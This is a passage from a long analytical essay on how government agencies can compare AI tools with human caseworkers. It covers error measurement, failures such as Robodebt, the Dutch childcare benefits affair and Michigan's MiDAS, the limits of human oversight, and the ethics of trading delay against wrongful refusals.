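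Kleinberg and colleagues reduced the problem by using differences between judges. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants while a strict one releases 80. Twelve of the lenient judge's 90 fail to appear, as do ten of the strict judge's 80. The researcher asks the model to pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90. If five of those ten failed to appear, jailing all ten would leave 80 people released and seven failures, three fewer than under the strict judge. The researcher knows the outcome for everyone in this calculation.

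The method can't cover defendants whom even the most lenient judge jails, so the researchers had to simulate the results for these defendants under several assumptions about what the judges had seen.

### Putting limits on the difference

When an agency can't calculate the difference in predictive performance between an algorithm and its officials, it may still be able to calculate the smallest and largest values the difference could have. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) provides a method for this. The method allows for the possibility that officials used information missing from the data, and it leaves out uncertainty that affects the algorithm and the officials equally.

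Suppose an analyst has records for 1,000 bail cases and runs the algorithm on all of them. A decision is right if it jails someone who would offend if released, or releases someone who would not.

| | Algorithm would release | Algorithm would jail |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge released** | 600 | 100, of whom 40 offended |
| **Judge jailed** | 100, outcome unknown | 200, outcome unknown |

The judge and the algorithm agree in 800 cases, so in those they are right or wrong together. That includes the 200 people whom both would jail, so their unknown outcomes can't affect the gap between judge and algorithm. Of the 100 people whom only the judge released, 40 offended, so the algorithm is correct on 40 of them and the judge on 60, which puts the algorithm 20 behind.

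Everything now depends on the 100 people whom only the judge jailed. If f of them would have offended, the algorithm is right about 100 − f and the judge about f:

algorithm's lead in right decisions = (100 − 2f) − 20 = 80 − 2f

The algorithm is better than the judge if f is below 40. With no further information, f could be anything from 0 to 100, so the algorithm could be anywhere from 8 percentage points better (80 more right decisions) to 12 points worse (120 fewer). An analyst who worked out limits for the algorithm and the judge separately and then subtracted them would get a much wider range, from 28 points better to 32 points worse, because they would count the uncertainty about the 200 shared cases twice.

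To narrow the range, the analyst must assume how much the judge's private information mattered. Suppose 30% of released defendants with similar files offended. If he assumes that 30% to 35% of those the judge jailed would have offended, the algorithm leads by 10 to 20 decisions. If he allows for a rate of up to 60%, the algorithm could be anywhere from 20 decisions ahead to 40 behind, so the comparison is inconclusive. The data don't show which assumption is right. Comparing lenient and strict officials can help, as in the bail study, but some agencies don't record who made each decision.

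Guerdan and colleagues tested their method on about 48,000 records of patients whom doctors had considered for a special care programme. The doctors already used a risk score, and the researchers tested whether the score alone would do better. Under their assumption about hidden information, the score alone did worse on one measure, the share of rejected patients who didn't need the programme. This held for every group they examined except White patients under 65, for whom the range of possible differences included zero. Subtracting separate limits gave a clear answer only for patients aged 65 and over. The researchers don't treat the findings as conclusive, partly because they used a synthetic copy of the records.

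An agency can check in advance whether the exercise is worthwhile. D'Amour shows that, without extra assumptions, the width of the range depends on the share of cases that officials refused and the AI would approve. If both kinds of error count equally, the width is twice that share. In the bail example the share is 10%, so the range is 20 points wide. If the AI would reverse only 1% of cases in this way, the range is two points wide, and even a modest difference might be clear.

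More recent work still needs assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers only under strong conditions, chiefly that the recorded facts explain any link between officials' choices and the outcomes.

The method doesn't work in two common situations. In asylum cases, even a grant doesn't reveal whether the applicant would have faced persecution, so neither column of the table has a known outcome. When a caseworker keeps the final decision, as with the disability summary tool, an agency can't rerun old cases to see what she would have decided with the tool's help, so it needs a live trial.

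### A minimum procedure for an agency with no error data

An agency that has never measured its own errors can produce a usable estimate in a few months:

1. Draw a random sample from every kind of outcome, including grants, refusals and claims closed as withdrawn. A sample of claims in payment can't reveal a wrong refusal.
2. Remove the original decision, the official's name, any appeal result and any AI output. Leave only the evidence the agency had on the date it decided.
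3. Have two officials who have never seen the case decide each file separately and write down their main reason.
4. Report how often they disagree, before anyone discusses the files.
5. Give a senior panel all the disputed files, plus a random sample of those on which the two officials agreed. The panel should include someone from outside the agency, such as a retired tribunal judge. It decides each file blind, then compares its answer with the original decision and classes that decision as right, wrong, or within the range the law allows.

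Suppose Ruth's agency samples 200 grants and 200 refusals. The two officials disagree about 80 of the 400 files, or 20%. The panel reads these 80 and finds 16 wrong refusals and eight wrong grants among the original decisions. It also reads 80 of the 320 files the officials agreed about and finds three wrong refusals and one wrong grant. Each of these errors counts as four, because the panel read only a quarter of the files the officials agreed about.

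| | Wrong refusals | Wrong grants |
|---|---|---|
| **Found in the 80 disputed files** | 16 | 8 |
| **Estimated in the 320 agreed files** | 12 | 4 |
| **Estimated total** | 28 of 200 refusals (14%) | 12 of 200 grants (6%) |

If the panel had read only the disputed files, it would have missed 16 of the estimated 40 errors. The 16 is a rough estimate. The panel found four errors in the 80 agreed files it read, so the true number among all 320 could plausibly be from about four to 40. The agency should publish that range and have the panel read more agreed files if it can. If the agency normally refuses more claims than it grants, it also has to weight the two rates by the actual numbers of refusals and grants before it combines them.

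The agency should report the 20% disagreement rate separately from the estimated error rates. Anyone can recount the disagreements, but the error rates depend on the panel's view of the law, and a different panel might produce different rates. A supplier that compares its tool's errors with the officials' disagreements is comparing two different things.

If each reading takes two hours, 800 readings take 1,600 hours, about a year's work for one caseworker. Caseworkers would otherwise spend that time deciding real claims. The agency gets a set of files with carefully considered answers, which it can also use to test the AI.

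## Measuring AI failures on the same terms

An agency can run an AI system on the 400 files its panel has already judged, and count the system's wrong refusals and wrong grants the same way it counted those of its officials. But two processes that each get 1% of cases wrong can do very different amounts of harm, depending on whether the errors happen one at a time or all together, and an average error rate doesn't show which.

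If an agency decides 100,000 claims a year and each has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, it should expect 1,000 errors a year. The standard deviation is √(100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 31, so the total will be between about 940 and 1,060 in 19 years out of 20. A system that makes no individual errors, but has a 1% chance each year of a fault that corrupts every decision, such as a wrongly coded rule, also averages 1,000 errors a year. But it will make no errors in 99 years out of 100 and 100,000 in the remaining year.

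The second pattern is a common-cause failure, meaning one fault that produces the same error in many cases at once. Most real systems fall somewhere between the two patterns, and a general formula covers them all:

standard deviation = √(N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ])

N is the number of cases, p is the error rate, and ρ is the correlation between errors in any two cases. ρ is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when either every case fails or none does. If ρ is only 0.001, the standard deviation is about 316, ten times the figure for independent errors. A test on a few hundred files can't detect a correlation that small.

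Such a test can also get the average wrong. A tool might make independent errors in 0.5% of cases and have a 5% chance each year of a fault that spoils a tenth of that year's cases. Its long-run average would be about 1,000 errors a year, but in 19 years out of 20 a test would show only half that rate.

Errors that happen all at once do more harm partly because the system for correcting them has a fixed capacity. Suppose half of the people wrongly refused appeal, and the tribunal can hear 300 extra appeals a month. A thousand independent errors spread over a year lead to about 42 appeals a month, which the tribunal has room for. If 100,000 claims are wrongly refused at once, the tribunal receives 50,000 appeals and takes almost 14 years to hear them.

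Common faults do have one advantage, which is that they can be easier to undo. Once someone has found a bad rule, the agency can search its records for every case the rule touched, whereas 1,000 independent errors require 1,000 separate discoveries. The damage therefore depends heavily on how long the fault lasts:

people harmed = cases per month × share affected × months until the agency stops the fault

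A fault that affects a tenth of the agency's claims harms about 830 people a month. The fault will have harmed about 1,700 people if the agency stops it after two months, and about 40,000 if the agency stops it after four years.

### Three large failures

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the scheme spread a benefit recipient's income from tax records evenly over a period and compared the result with what she had reported each fortnight. For example, a student might earn A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the second half. Spread over 26 fortnights, her pay comes to A$500 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight on benefits. If a recipient could not explain the mismatch,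 the government raised a debt against her.

The averaging was simple arithmetic and involved no AI. Officials had previously checked such mismatches by hand and could ask employers for pay records. The damaging choices were to treat an average as proof of a debt and to make recipients disprove it. Government lawyers had doubted the method's legality in 2014, before the scheme began, and the proposal that went to Cabinet left out the averaging. Tribunal members later rejected the method in many cases, but the scheme continued.

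The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million. Some of them owed money, since the settlement has a category for people whose recalculated debt was at least as large as the amount recovered. A first settlement in 2021 paid A$112 million. In June 2026 the court approved another of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. SBS, an Australian broadcaster, reported that about 125,000 registered claimants would share the compensation. The last payments are due by the end of July 2028, 13 years after the scheme started.

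Machine learning was only part of the Dutch childcare benefits affair. In 2013 the tax authority began using a self-learning model to score applications for risk and select those with the highest scores for officials to check by hand. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* describes how the model treated lacking Dutch citizenship as a risk factor and officials received no explanation of a high score.

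People set the penalties, and they read the law as all-or-nothing. A parent who could not account for a small part of her childcare costs had to repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court upheld that reading until October 2019. In 2017, the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of one group of 232 families, about three years after officials had stopped their payments. An early estimate put the number of wronged parents at about 26,000, and that number later grew. The government resigned in January 2021 and promised each recognised victim at least €30,000.

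In Michigan, the status quo had the opposite problem. State auditors found that the unemployment agency may have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had collected no fraud penalties for more than three years (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). In October 2013 the agency switched on MiDAS, which compared employers' records with claims, sent questionnaires about mismatches and could decide by itself that a claimant had committed fraud.

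In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed fixed "logic trees" that the agency had written. If a claimant did not answer the questionnaire within 10 or 14 days, the logic trees led to a finding of deliberate fraud. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding even when the claimant indicated that the mistake was unintentional. Patti Jo Cahoo, who did not answer, received a demand to repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty.

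Michigan's unemployment agency ended automated fraud findings in August 2015. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the results for 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed. Officials reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings made by computer alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. Most of the people cleared had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. The widely quoted 93% error rate comes from an earlier review of only 22,427 cases, reported by the Associated Press (2017).

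None of these percentages can be compared with a caseworker's error rate, because they are shares of fraud findings rather than of all claims. Suppose 500 of 100,000 claimants commit fraud, and a system catches all of them but also accuses 1% of the honest ones. It makes 995 false accusations, so two-thirds of its fraud findings are wrong even though it misjudges only 1% of claimants. To compare such a system with officials, an assessor needs to know, for each, what share of fraud findings are wrong and what share of all claimants are misjudged.

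| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Michigan's MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI, fixed rules or policy** | Fixed calculation, and a policy of making recipients disprove debts | A learning model chose whom to check, and a harsh policy set the repayments | Fixed rules that treated silence as fraud |
| **Human work it replaced** | Checking income mismatches by hand | Choosing applications to check | Deciding whether a mismatch was fraud |
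| **People affected** | About 433,000 | At least 26,000 parents | 49,910 in the cases reviewed |
| **Time until it stopped** | Four years and four months | About six years from the model's start to the change in the law's interpretation | One year and ten months |
| **Main redress** | Settlements of A$112 million and up to A$548.5 million | At least €30,000 for each recognised victim | Refunds of $20.8 million, then a $20 million settlement |

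In all three cases, somebody had noticed the problem long before the agency ended it. An assessment should therefore estimate separately how long the agency would take to detect a fault and how long it would then take to act. Better logs speed up detection, but they do little to speed up action if managers have promised savings. Robodebt, for example, was part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

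### When people fail in common

Defenders of AI can reply that officials also make the same mistakes as one another, because they work from the same guidance, targets and training. In a very large Australian example, which began before Robodebt, the welfare agency spread a person's wages evenly across benefit fortnights when her pay period overlapped two or more of them. This practice, called income apportionment, was unlawful. It could assign earnings to a fortnight when she had not worked, making her benefit too high or too low.

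The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in *Lessons in lawfulness* (Anderson, 2023) that the agency used the method from at least 2003 until December 2020. Unlike Robodebt, the method relied on each person's own payslips. The agency misread the law in good faith, and everyone who followed its instructions repeated the mistake.

The University of Sydney's *The ghost of Robodebt* (2025) puts the total at more than 5.3 million debts, worth A$4.31 billion and affecting almost three million people. That is about seven times as many people as Robodebt affected, though the typical harm was probably smaller. The median debt was A$330, and the A$4.31 billion includes money people did owe. When the agency checked a sample, it found it had overcharged 64% of people, undercharged 29%, and owed another 4% a full refund.

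Redress has been much weaker than for Robodebt. An analysis published by Australia's Office of Impact Analysis (2025) estimated that reopening the debts would take thousands of officials many years. In December 2025, Parliament instead made the old method retrospectively lawful. People can apply for up to A$600 per debt, according to Services Australia (2026), the agency that pays benefits.

A blind second decision or a comparison of officials' grant rates would probably not have revealed this shared error. An assessor can look for shared faults in the present process by listing every instruction, target, form and training course that applies to most cases, then having an outside lawyer check a sample against the law itself. She should examine the AI's rules, prompts and training data in the same way.

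The reply therefore refutes the assumption that human errors are independent, but the risks still aren't equal. Software can apply a bad rule much faster than staff can. Kohl reports in *Automated Stategraft* that MiDAS decided more fraud cases in under two years than Michigan's agency had handled in either of the previous two decades. Staff may also resist a rule that seems unjust. Before MiDAS, a consultant had complained that Michigan's staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalty was too harsh. That reluctance probably let some fraud go unpunished, and it also protected honest claimants from a fourfold penalty.

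### Harms that an error count misses

An error does less damage if the person affected can find out why it happened and challenge it. MiDAS's notices explained why the agency believed it had overpaid someone, but not why it believed the person had lied. Because MiDAS reopened claims going back to 2007, it sent some notices to addresses that people had left years before. Anyone who missed the 30-day appeal deadline could lose the chance to argue their innocence. Kohl reports that the agency was still taking some of these people's wages and tax refunds years after it had apologised.

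A system that makes appeals harder also distorts the statistics, because fewer people appeal and an agency that measures errors by successful appeals will appear to have improved. A better measure is the share of known wrong decisions that the agency corrects within, say, six months. The assessor can calculate this for the status quo from the errors the panel finds in old files. She can also ask a few claimants to read a refusal letter, written by a caseworker or by the AI, and explain what evidence would change the result.

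The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies that automate decisions offer a clear route to review, explain the process in plain language and publish the rules for experts to examine. It also called for a system to bring significant tribunal rulings to senior officials' attention. Such a system would help with human faults too. In early 2021, for example, tribunal rulings forced the agency to recalculate debts based on income apportionment.

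Errors can also fall mostly on one group. A 1% error rate across 100,000 cases could mean that everyone faces the same 1% risk, or that all 1,000 errors fall on a group of 10,000 people, who face a 10% risk. Robodebt's income averaging was harmless for people with steady pay but wrong for many with irregular work, who are common among benefit recipients. The assessor should report error rates by group for both processes. The groups should include those protected by discrimination law and those defined by their circumstances, such as people with irregular hours or several illnesses.

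The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision by one decision-maker is not necessarily wrong, but that applying the same arbitrary standard everywhere can shut a person out of a wide range of opportunities without good reason. Suppose 100,000 people each apply to five agencies for help they are entitled to, and each agency wrongly refuses 10% of them, for a total of 50,000 wrong refusals. If the agencies' errors are independent, about one person is refused by all five. If the agencies all use the same model and it rejects the same people each time, 10,000 people are refused by all five.

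The present process gives applicants some protection against repeated mistakes, because an official at the second agency may disagree with the first. The same inconsistency makes asylum decisions unfair. But shared records and guidance can lead officials to repeat each other's mistakes, so an assessor shouldn't assume that today's refusals are independent. She can check by following a sample of people across programmes and counting how many were wrongly refused more than once.

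Wrong decisions also create work for other people. If 1,000 wrong refusals lead to 500 appeals, and each appeal takes a judge and staff 12 hours, the tribunal spends 6,000 hours on them. Other people wait longer for their cases to be heard, and the comparison should include that delay. In the year after the ombudsman's statement on income apportionment, people lodged 531 appeals and 530 complaints, according to the University of Sydney. The agency assigned 150 staff to the problem, at a cost of more than A$17 million a year, and finalised 83 cases in five months.

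### Why a human reviewer may not help

Agencies often answer concerns about these harms by keeping an official in charge of the final decision. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that rely on such oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, a rule an agency can satisfy by having someone approve each result with a click. Others require that officials be free to disagree with the system, or call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

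Green found little evidence that any of these approaches works reliably. People tend to defer to automated advice even after training and instructions to verify it. London police trusted matches from a live facial recognition system far more than its accuracy justified. American judges regularly overrule risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores favored release, and they do this more often when the defendant is Black. Explanations can increase people's trust in a wrong answer. In one exception, staff using a child welfare tool in Pennsylvania caught many of its errors.

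Another limit appeared in Michigan, where staff could make fraud findings themselves but used the same logic trees as the computer, so a person who followed the rules reproduced the fault. The consultant had proposed that examiners review each recommendation and get a manager's approval to reject one. This would have added a human check but made it easier to agree with the system than to overrule it.

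Later experiments had mixed results. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. But when people alone outperformed the AI, the combination tended to do better than either. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy on hiring and lending decisions, and found that they were as likely to follow a discriminatory system's advice as a fair one's.

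People can also defer to one another. In Dutch experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that participants followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. An agency whose managers approve caseworkers' decisions without reading the files already has this weakness, and the assessor should measure it as well as deference to AI.

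The value of a reviewer depends on two rates. If the tool is wrong in a share e of cases, the reviewer catches a share c of its errors, and she wrongly changes a share w of its correct answers, then:

final error rate = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

The disability tool misstates a fact in 3% of files. A caseworker who catches two-thirds of these errors and introduces none reduces the rate to 1%. If she catches only a fifth and introduces errors into 1% of the correct summaries, the rate rises to about 3.4%, and the agency has also paid for her time. Green would require the agency to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before adopting the system, and to submit that evidence for public review. If an assessment reports "human in the loop" as a safeguard without estimating c (the share of errors caught) and w (the share of correct summaries made wrong), readers can't tell whether the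 review reduces errors.

### Errors in language models

The three large failures came from systems that scored people or applied rules to them. Language models used in casework mostly write text, and they can leave out a fact, invent one, or change the emphasis while keeping every fact correct. In the Home Office's trial, staff set aside 9% of the AI's interview summaries as inaccurate or missing references, which gives a rough rate for the more obvious faults.

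Changes of emphasis are harder to count. In 2025 Sam Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, published a test using the real case notes of 617 people receiving social care in London. Rickman made copies of the notes that differed only in the person's gender, had several models summarise both versions and compared 29,616 pairs of summaries. Summaries by Google's Gemma described men's health problems more often and more directly than women's, while those by Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference. A woman might receive less care if her summary plays down her difficulties, yet a checker who read only that summary could find nothing false in it. An agency has to compare matched files to detect this kind of error, and it can test caseworkers' own notes in the same way.

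Models can also make a statement broader than the evidence. In 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee examined almost 5,000 AI summaries of scientific texts and found that the models' odds of overgeneralising were nearly five times those of human writers. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. The study did not cover case files, but the same error in one could turn "she cannot walk far on bad days" into "she cannot walk far" and lead to a wrong grant.

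These figures are already old, because Gemma and Llama 3 date from 2024. An agency buying a system at the end of 2026 would get a much more capable model, which it should not reject because an old one failed or accept because a related one passed. Human performance also changes when experienced staff leave or the law is amended, but an agency seldom replaces all its caseworkers at once. A supplier can replace the model with one update, and any new fault will then appear in every office at the same time.

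An agency should therefore record the exact model, instructions and settings behind each result, and repeat the test when any of them changes. It should also withhold the test files from the supplier, who might otherwise tune the system to them. When a model is updated, the assessor should compare which files each version got wrong, as well as how many. Suppose the old model misstated 12 of the 400 test files and the new one misstates eight. If only three of those eight are among the original 12, the update has corrected nine errors and introduced five, and the assessor needs to read the five newly misstated files to see whether the errors have a common cause.

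## Deciding which harms may be set against each other

Once an agency has estimated the harms from delay, officials' errors and the AI's failures, it could add them up and choose the option with the smallest total. That would let shorter waits for many people justify new errors for a few. Whether this is acceptable is a moral and legal question that better measurement can't settle.

Suppose Ruth's agency decides 12,000 disability claims a year, and an AI system would cut the average wait from eight months to five. At present, 100 claimants a year lose their homes because their money arrives too late. The system would reduce that number to 30, but it would also wrongly refuse 40 people whom today's caseworkers would have approved, and those 40 would lose their homes. The total would fall from 100 to 70. Because the harm in both cases is losing a home, the agency's director only has to decide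 whether saving 70 people's homes can justify causing 40 others to lose theirs, without also having to decide how much waiting is as bad as a wrong refusal.

### The case for offsetting

People harmed by delay are as real as people harmed by software. The director can't name in advance either the 70 people whom delay would harm or the 40 whom the software would harm. If she rejects the system to protect the 40, she leaves the 70 to be evicted, and she owes them an explanation too.

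Offsetting may even be in each claimant's interest. Before anyone knows whose claim will go wrong, the system reduces the average claimant's risk of eviction from 0.83% to 0.58%. A claimant who wanted only to keep her home, and did not know how the system would process her claim, would choose the system.

The director may still feel that causing 40 evictions is worse than failing to prevent 70. Psychologists have found that people often prefer a harm that results from inaction to a smaller harm that results from action, a tendency called omission bias. *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (Ritov and Baron, 2012) describes experiments in which people imagined deciding whether to vaccinate a child. In one version, a disease would kill 10 in 10,000 children, and a vaccine would prevent the disease but kill some children itself. Most participants would accept the vaccine only if it was much safer than the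 disease, and the reluctant ones tolerated about five deaths in 10,000 on average. A director with the same attitude would let the system cause at most 35 evictions to prevent 70, so she would reject a system that causes 40.

Participants were even more reluctant to vaccinate when told that some children belonged to a "risk group" for death from the vaccine, although the overall risk was the same and no test could identify the group. Ritov and Baron consider this information irrelevant because a parent couldn't act on it. An agency often can act on such information because it can test which kinds of file the system misreads, so the director has good reason to find out who the 40 are likely to be.

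She may also favour the present process because it is already there. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave students imaginary decisions, such as how to invest an inheritance. Some students saw a neutral list of options, and others saw the same list with one option described as the existing arrangement. Students chose an option more often when it was the existing one. To illustrate the size of the effect, the paper describes an election in which two candidates would otherwise tie. If one already held the office, the incumbent would win 59% to 41%. With four equally popular candidates, the incumbent would get 38.5% and each challenger 20.5%.

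The relative advantage grew with the number of options, which matters for an assessment that compares the present process with several alternatives. The director could copy the neutral version of the experiment by giving reviewers a description of each option that doesn't reveal which one is in use. She would need outside reviewers because her own staff would recognise their process.

In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the original scenarios and found the bias in three, including one about dividing a budget. It didn't appear clearly in the fourth, a choice of car colour. These choices were imaginary, but Samuelson and Zeckhauser expect the bias to be stronger in real organisations, where people have lived with the existing arrangement and may have defended it to others.

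Status quo bias and omission bias can have opposite effects. If an agency already uses an AI system and must sign a new contract to keep it, status quo bias favours signing, while omission bias favours letting the old contract lapse.

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) suggests a way to detect status quo bias. If someone thinks a change would have bad consequences overall, she should consider the opposite change. If she thinks that would be bad too, she needs to explain why the present position is better than a change in either direction.

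The director objects to faster decisions with more wrong refusals. Having a second caseworker check every refusal would be the opposite change. Suppose this prevented 40 evictions but caused 70 others by lengthening the average wait to 11 months. If she rejects the second check because 70 evictions are worse than 40, the same reasoning supports the AI system. If she rejects both changes, she has to explain why the present balance between speed and accuracy is the best one, although it probably resulted from years of budget decisions that had little to do with accuracy.

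She may have a good answer. Switching to the system costs money and causes disruption, though Bostrom and Ord point out that these occur once while the benefits continue. The system might also carry a small risk of a common-cause failure. That risk belongs in the estimate of expected harm, and if the 40 evictions already include it, she needs another reason to count it again. The test is also less decisive for large changes, such as replacing every caseworker with software. Most importantly, it covers only consequences, and Bostrom and Ord leave open whether some actions are wrong even when their consequences are good.

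### The case against free offsetting

One of the 40 could object that the agency took away her home, whereas it only failed to rescue the people in the queue. Many philosophers think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Warren Quinn argued that the right not to be harmed by others is stronger than the right to their help. If other people could injure you whenever they stood to gain more than you would lose, you would have no real authority over your own body. On this view, preventing 70 evictions might not justify causing 40, although preventing 7,000 might.

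James Rachels challenged the distinction by imagining two men. One drowns his young cousin in the bath. The other plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. The men seem equally wicked, so Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. Quinn could accept that they are equally wicked, because neither had any justification. But he claims that doing harm needs a stronger justification than allowing it, and that claim applies to the director, who is looking for a justification.

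A stricter position treats some rights as limits on what an agency may do, whatever the total benefit. An asylum agency couldn't send a refugee back to be tortured even if that let a thousand others receive their papers a month earlier. The agency also owes each applicant a hearing before someone who will consider the evidence, and it can't deny one applicant that hearing just because the others are doing well.

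However, this can't mean a right never to suffer a mistake. Every process that refuses anyone will sometimes refuse the wrong person, so such a right would rule out decisions by caseworkers as well as by software. A more workable right would protect people from certain kinds of treatment, such as a refusal without reasons, a decision under a rule the agency knows to be unlawful, or removal from the country before an appeal.

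The claim to a human decision is of this kind. European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, with some exceptions. An applicant may want to explain something that the form has no box for to a person who can respond and is accountable for the result. She also needs reasons for the decision so that she can challenge a mistake. Making decisions faster for other people doesn't give her that chance to explain or those reasons.

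This objection is strong against automated refusals but weaker against alternatives to the present process in general. A person who has waited two years has not yet received a human decision or any reasons, and a caseworker who copies a standard paragraph into every refusal letter provides little of either.

The most difficult objection is that the people who gain and the people who lose are different. Someone who has a painful operation to avoid a worse illness gets the benefit herself, but a claimant who is evicted after a wrong refusal gets nothing from the 70 people who keep their homes. The vaccine experiments don't show that her complaint is a bias, because in those experiments the same child faces both the disease and the vaccine.

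The argument for offsetting, that every claimant's risk falls before anyone knows who will lose, depends on how the errors are spread. If all 40 errors fall on a group of 400 claimants with rare illnesses, each member has a 10% chance of losing her home because of the system. She would not have chosen the system, even though the average claimant would. An assessor should therefore check whether each identifiable group is better off, and treat the average benefit as a justification only if every group is.

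### Whether the state merely allows the harm of delay

The distinction between doing and allowing favours the present process only if the state allows delay rather than causes it. The distinction makes no difference for wrong refusals, because a refusal by a caseworker and a refusal by software are both acts of the agency. It therefore gives the agency no reason to prefer 50 wrong refusals by caseworkers to 30 by software.

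Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway trolley who will kill five people unless he steers onto another track, where he will kill one. Either way he kills someone, so he should kill fewer. Judith Jarvis Thomson replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch, who must choose between killing one person and letting five die. An agency that says it would rather leave people in a queue than harm them with software is describing itself as a bystander. But it looks more like the driver, because it sets the number of staff, decides what evidence to demand and often controls what people may do while they wait.

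Philosophers disagree about whether removing a protection counts as doing harm or merely allowing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeff McMahan thinks it counts as merely allowing harm only if the person who removes the protection also provided it, and the protection either needed more from her or was not yet working. When a state cuts its own caseworkers, it withdraws help that it provided and had to keep paying for, so on this account it merely allows the longer queue. But an asylum applicant's ability to earn a living doesn't come from the state, so if the state forbids her to work and she goes hungry while she waits, that counts as doing harm.

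Ruth's case falls between these two. Nobody forbids her to work, but the law entitles her to the benefit. Timothy Hall argues that the morality of denying someone a resource depends largely on who has a right to it. If the money is legally Ruth's, paying it eight months late is closer to withholding wages than to declining to give to charity.

Judges in Britain's House of Lords reached a similar conclusion about asylum applicants in *Regina v. Secretary of State for the Home Department ex parte Adam* (2005). The law denied housing and food to people who had not claimed asylum promptly, and officials would not consider letting them work until their claims had been pending for 12 months. One of them, Wayoka Limbuela, slept outside a police station for two nights and begged for food. The European Convention on Human Rights prohibits inhuman or degrading "treatment", so the judges had to decide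 whether the state was subjecting these people to treatment or just failing to help them.

Lord Bingham thought this was plainly treatment, because the same rules withheld support and stopped applicants from supporting themselves. A summary in the Global Health and Human Rights Database calls it "positive action directed against them". The ruling shows that a government can't describe a wait as inaction while ignoring the restrictions it imposes during the wait. But it doesn't turn every slow decision into something the state does to people, because Lord Bingham also made clear that the Convention creates no general duty to house the homeless and that the suffering must be severe.

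The Irish Supreme Court went further in *N.H.V -v- Minister for Justice & Equality and ors* (2017). The applicant had spent more than eight years in the asylum system without being allowed to seek work. Statewatch's *Right to work for asylum-seekers* (2017) quotes the judgment's description of the damage to his self-worth. The court held that a complete ban on seeking work was unconstitutional in principle when the asylum process had no time limit. The government responded by opting into the EU rules that give asylum applicants access to work, according to *Ireland*, a case summary from the European Database of Asylum Law.

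If an agency's own restrictions cause much of the harm of waiting, lifting them could reduce that harm without AI. An asylum agency, for example, shouldn't count applicants' lost earnings as a reason to accept a tool's errors without considering whether it could let them work while they wait.

### Delay as a breach of rights

An assessor who refuses to add up gains and losses across people can still count delay as a harm, because it can breach rights. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people the right to have their affairs handled impartially, fairly and within a reasonable time. The same right includes the administration's duty to give reasons for its decisions. Article 41 applies directly to EU institutions and agencies, while national authorities have related duties under EU law's general principle of good administration.

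Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires trials to be heard within a reasonable time. To decide whether a delay was reasonable, judges consider how complex the case was, how the applicant and the authorities behaved, and what was at stake. A temporary backlog excuses delay only if the state acts promptly to clear it. Article 6 doesn't cover asylum decisions, but other parts of the Convention can.

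The leading example is the European Court of Human Rights' *B.A.C. v. Greece* (2016). A Turkish political activist applied for asylum in Greece in January 2002 and appealed when officials refused him. In January 2003 an advisory board supported his claim. The minister then had 24 hours to decide, but still had not done so more than 12 years later. In the meantime, the activist could not enrol at university, open a bank account or get a driving licence. The rules also made a work permit very hard to obtain, and he worked in construction without one.

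The government argued that he had enjoyed the normal rights of an asylum seeker and had worked without difficulty. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed. It held that Greece had breached its duty to respect his private life, which included examining his claim promptly to keep his insecurity as short as possible. Desmet (2016), in *On a positive note*, notes that the court had never before found a violation because an asylum seeker had been left in uncertainty for so long. The court awarded him €4,000 for the harm, or about €330 for each year he waited.

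Rulings like this mean that keeping the present process doesn't automatically respect rights. For each option, an assessor can list how many people would wait beyond a reasonable time and how many would be refused without reasons or a proper hearing. She doesn't have to convert these breaches into units of welfare. But she can't choose between the options from the list alone when one has more breaches of one kind and fewer of another.

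It also excludes most ordinary delays. The Greek case involved a 12-year wait, a favourable opinion and no explanation. Ruth's eight months exceed the three-month limit in her agency's own law, but nothing in the ruling shows that they breach a human right. Shorter waits still matter to the people waiting, and the agency has to weigh them in some other way.

### Two formal compromises

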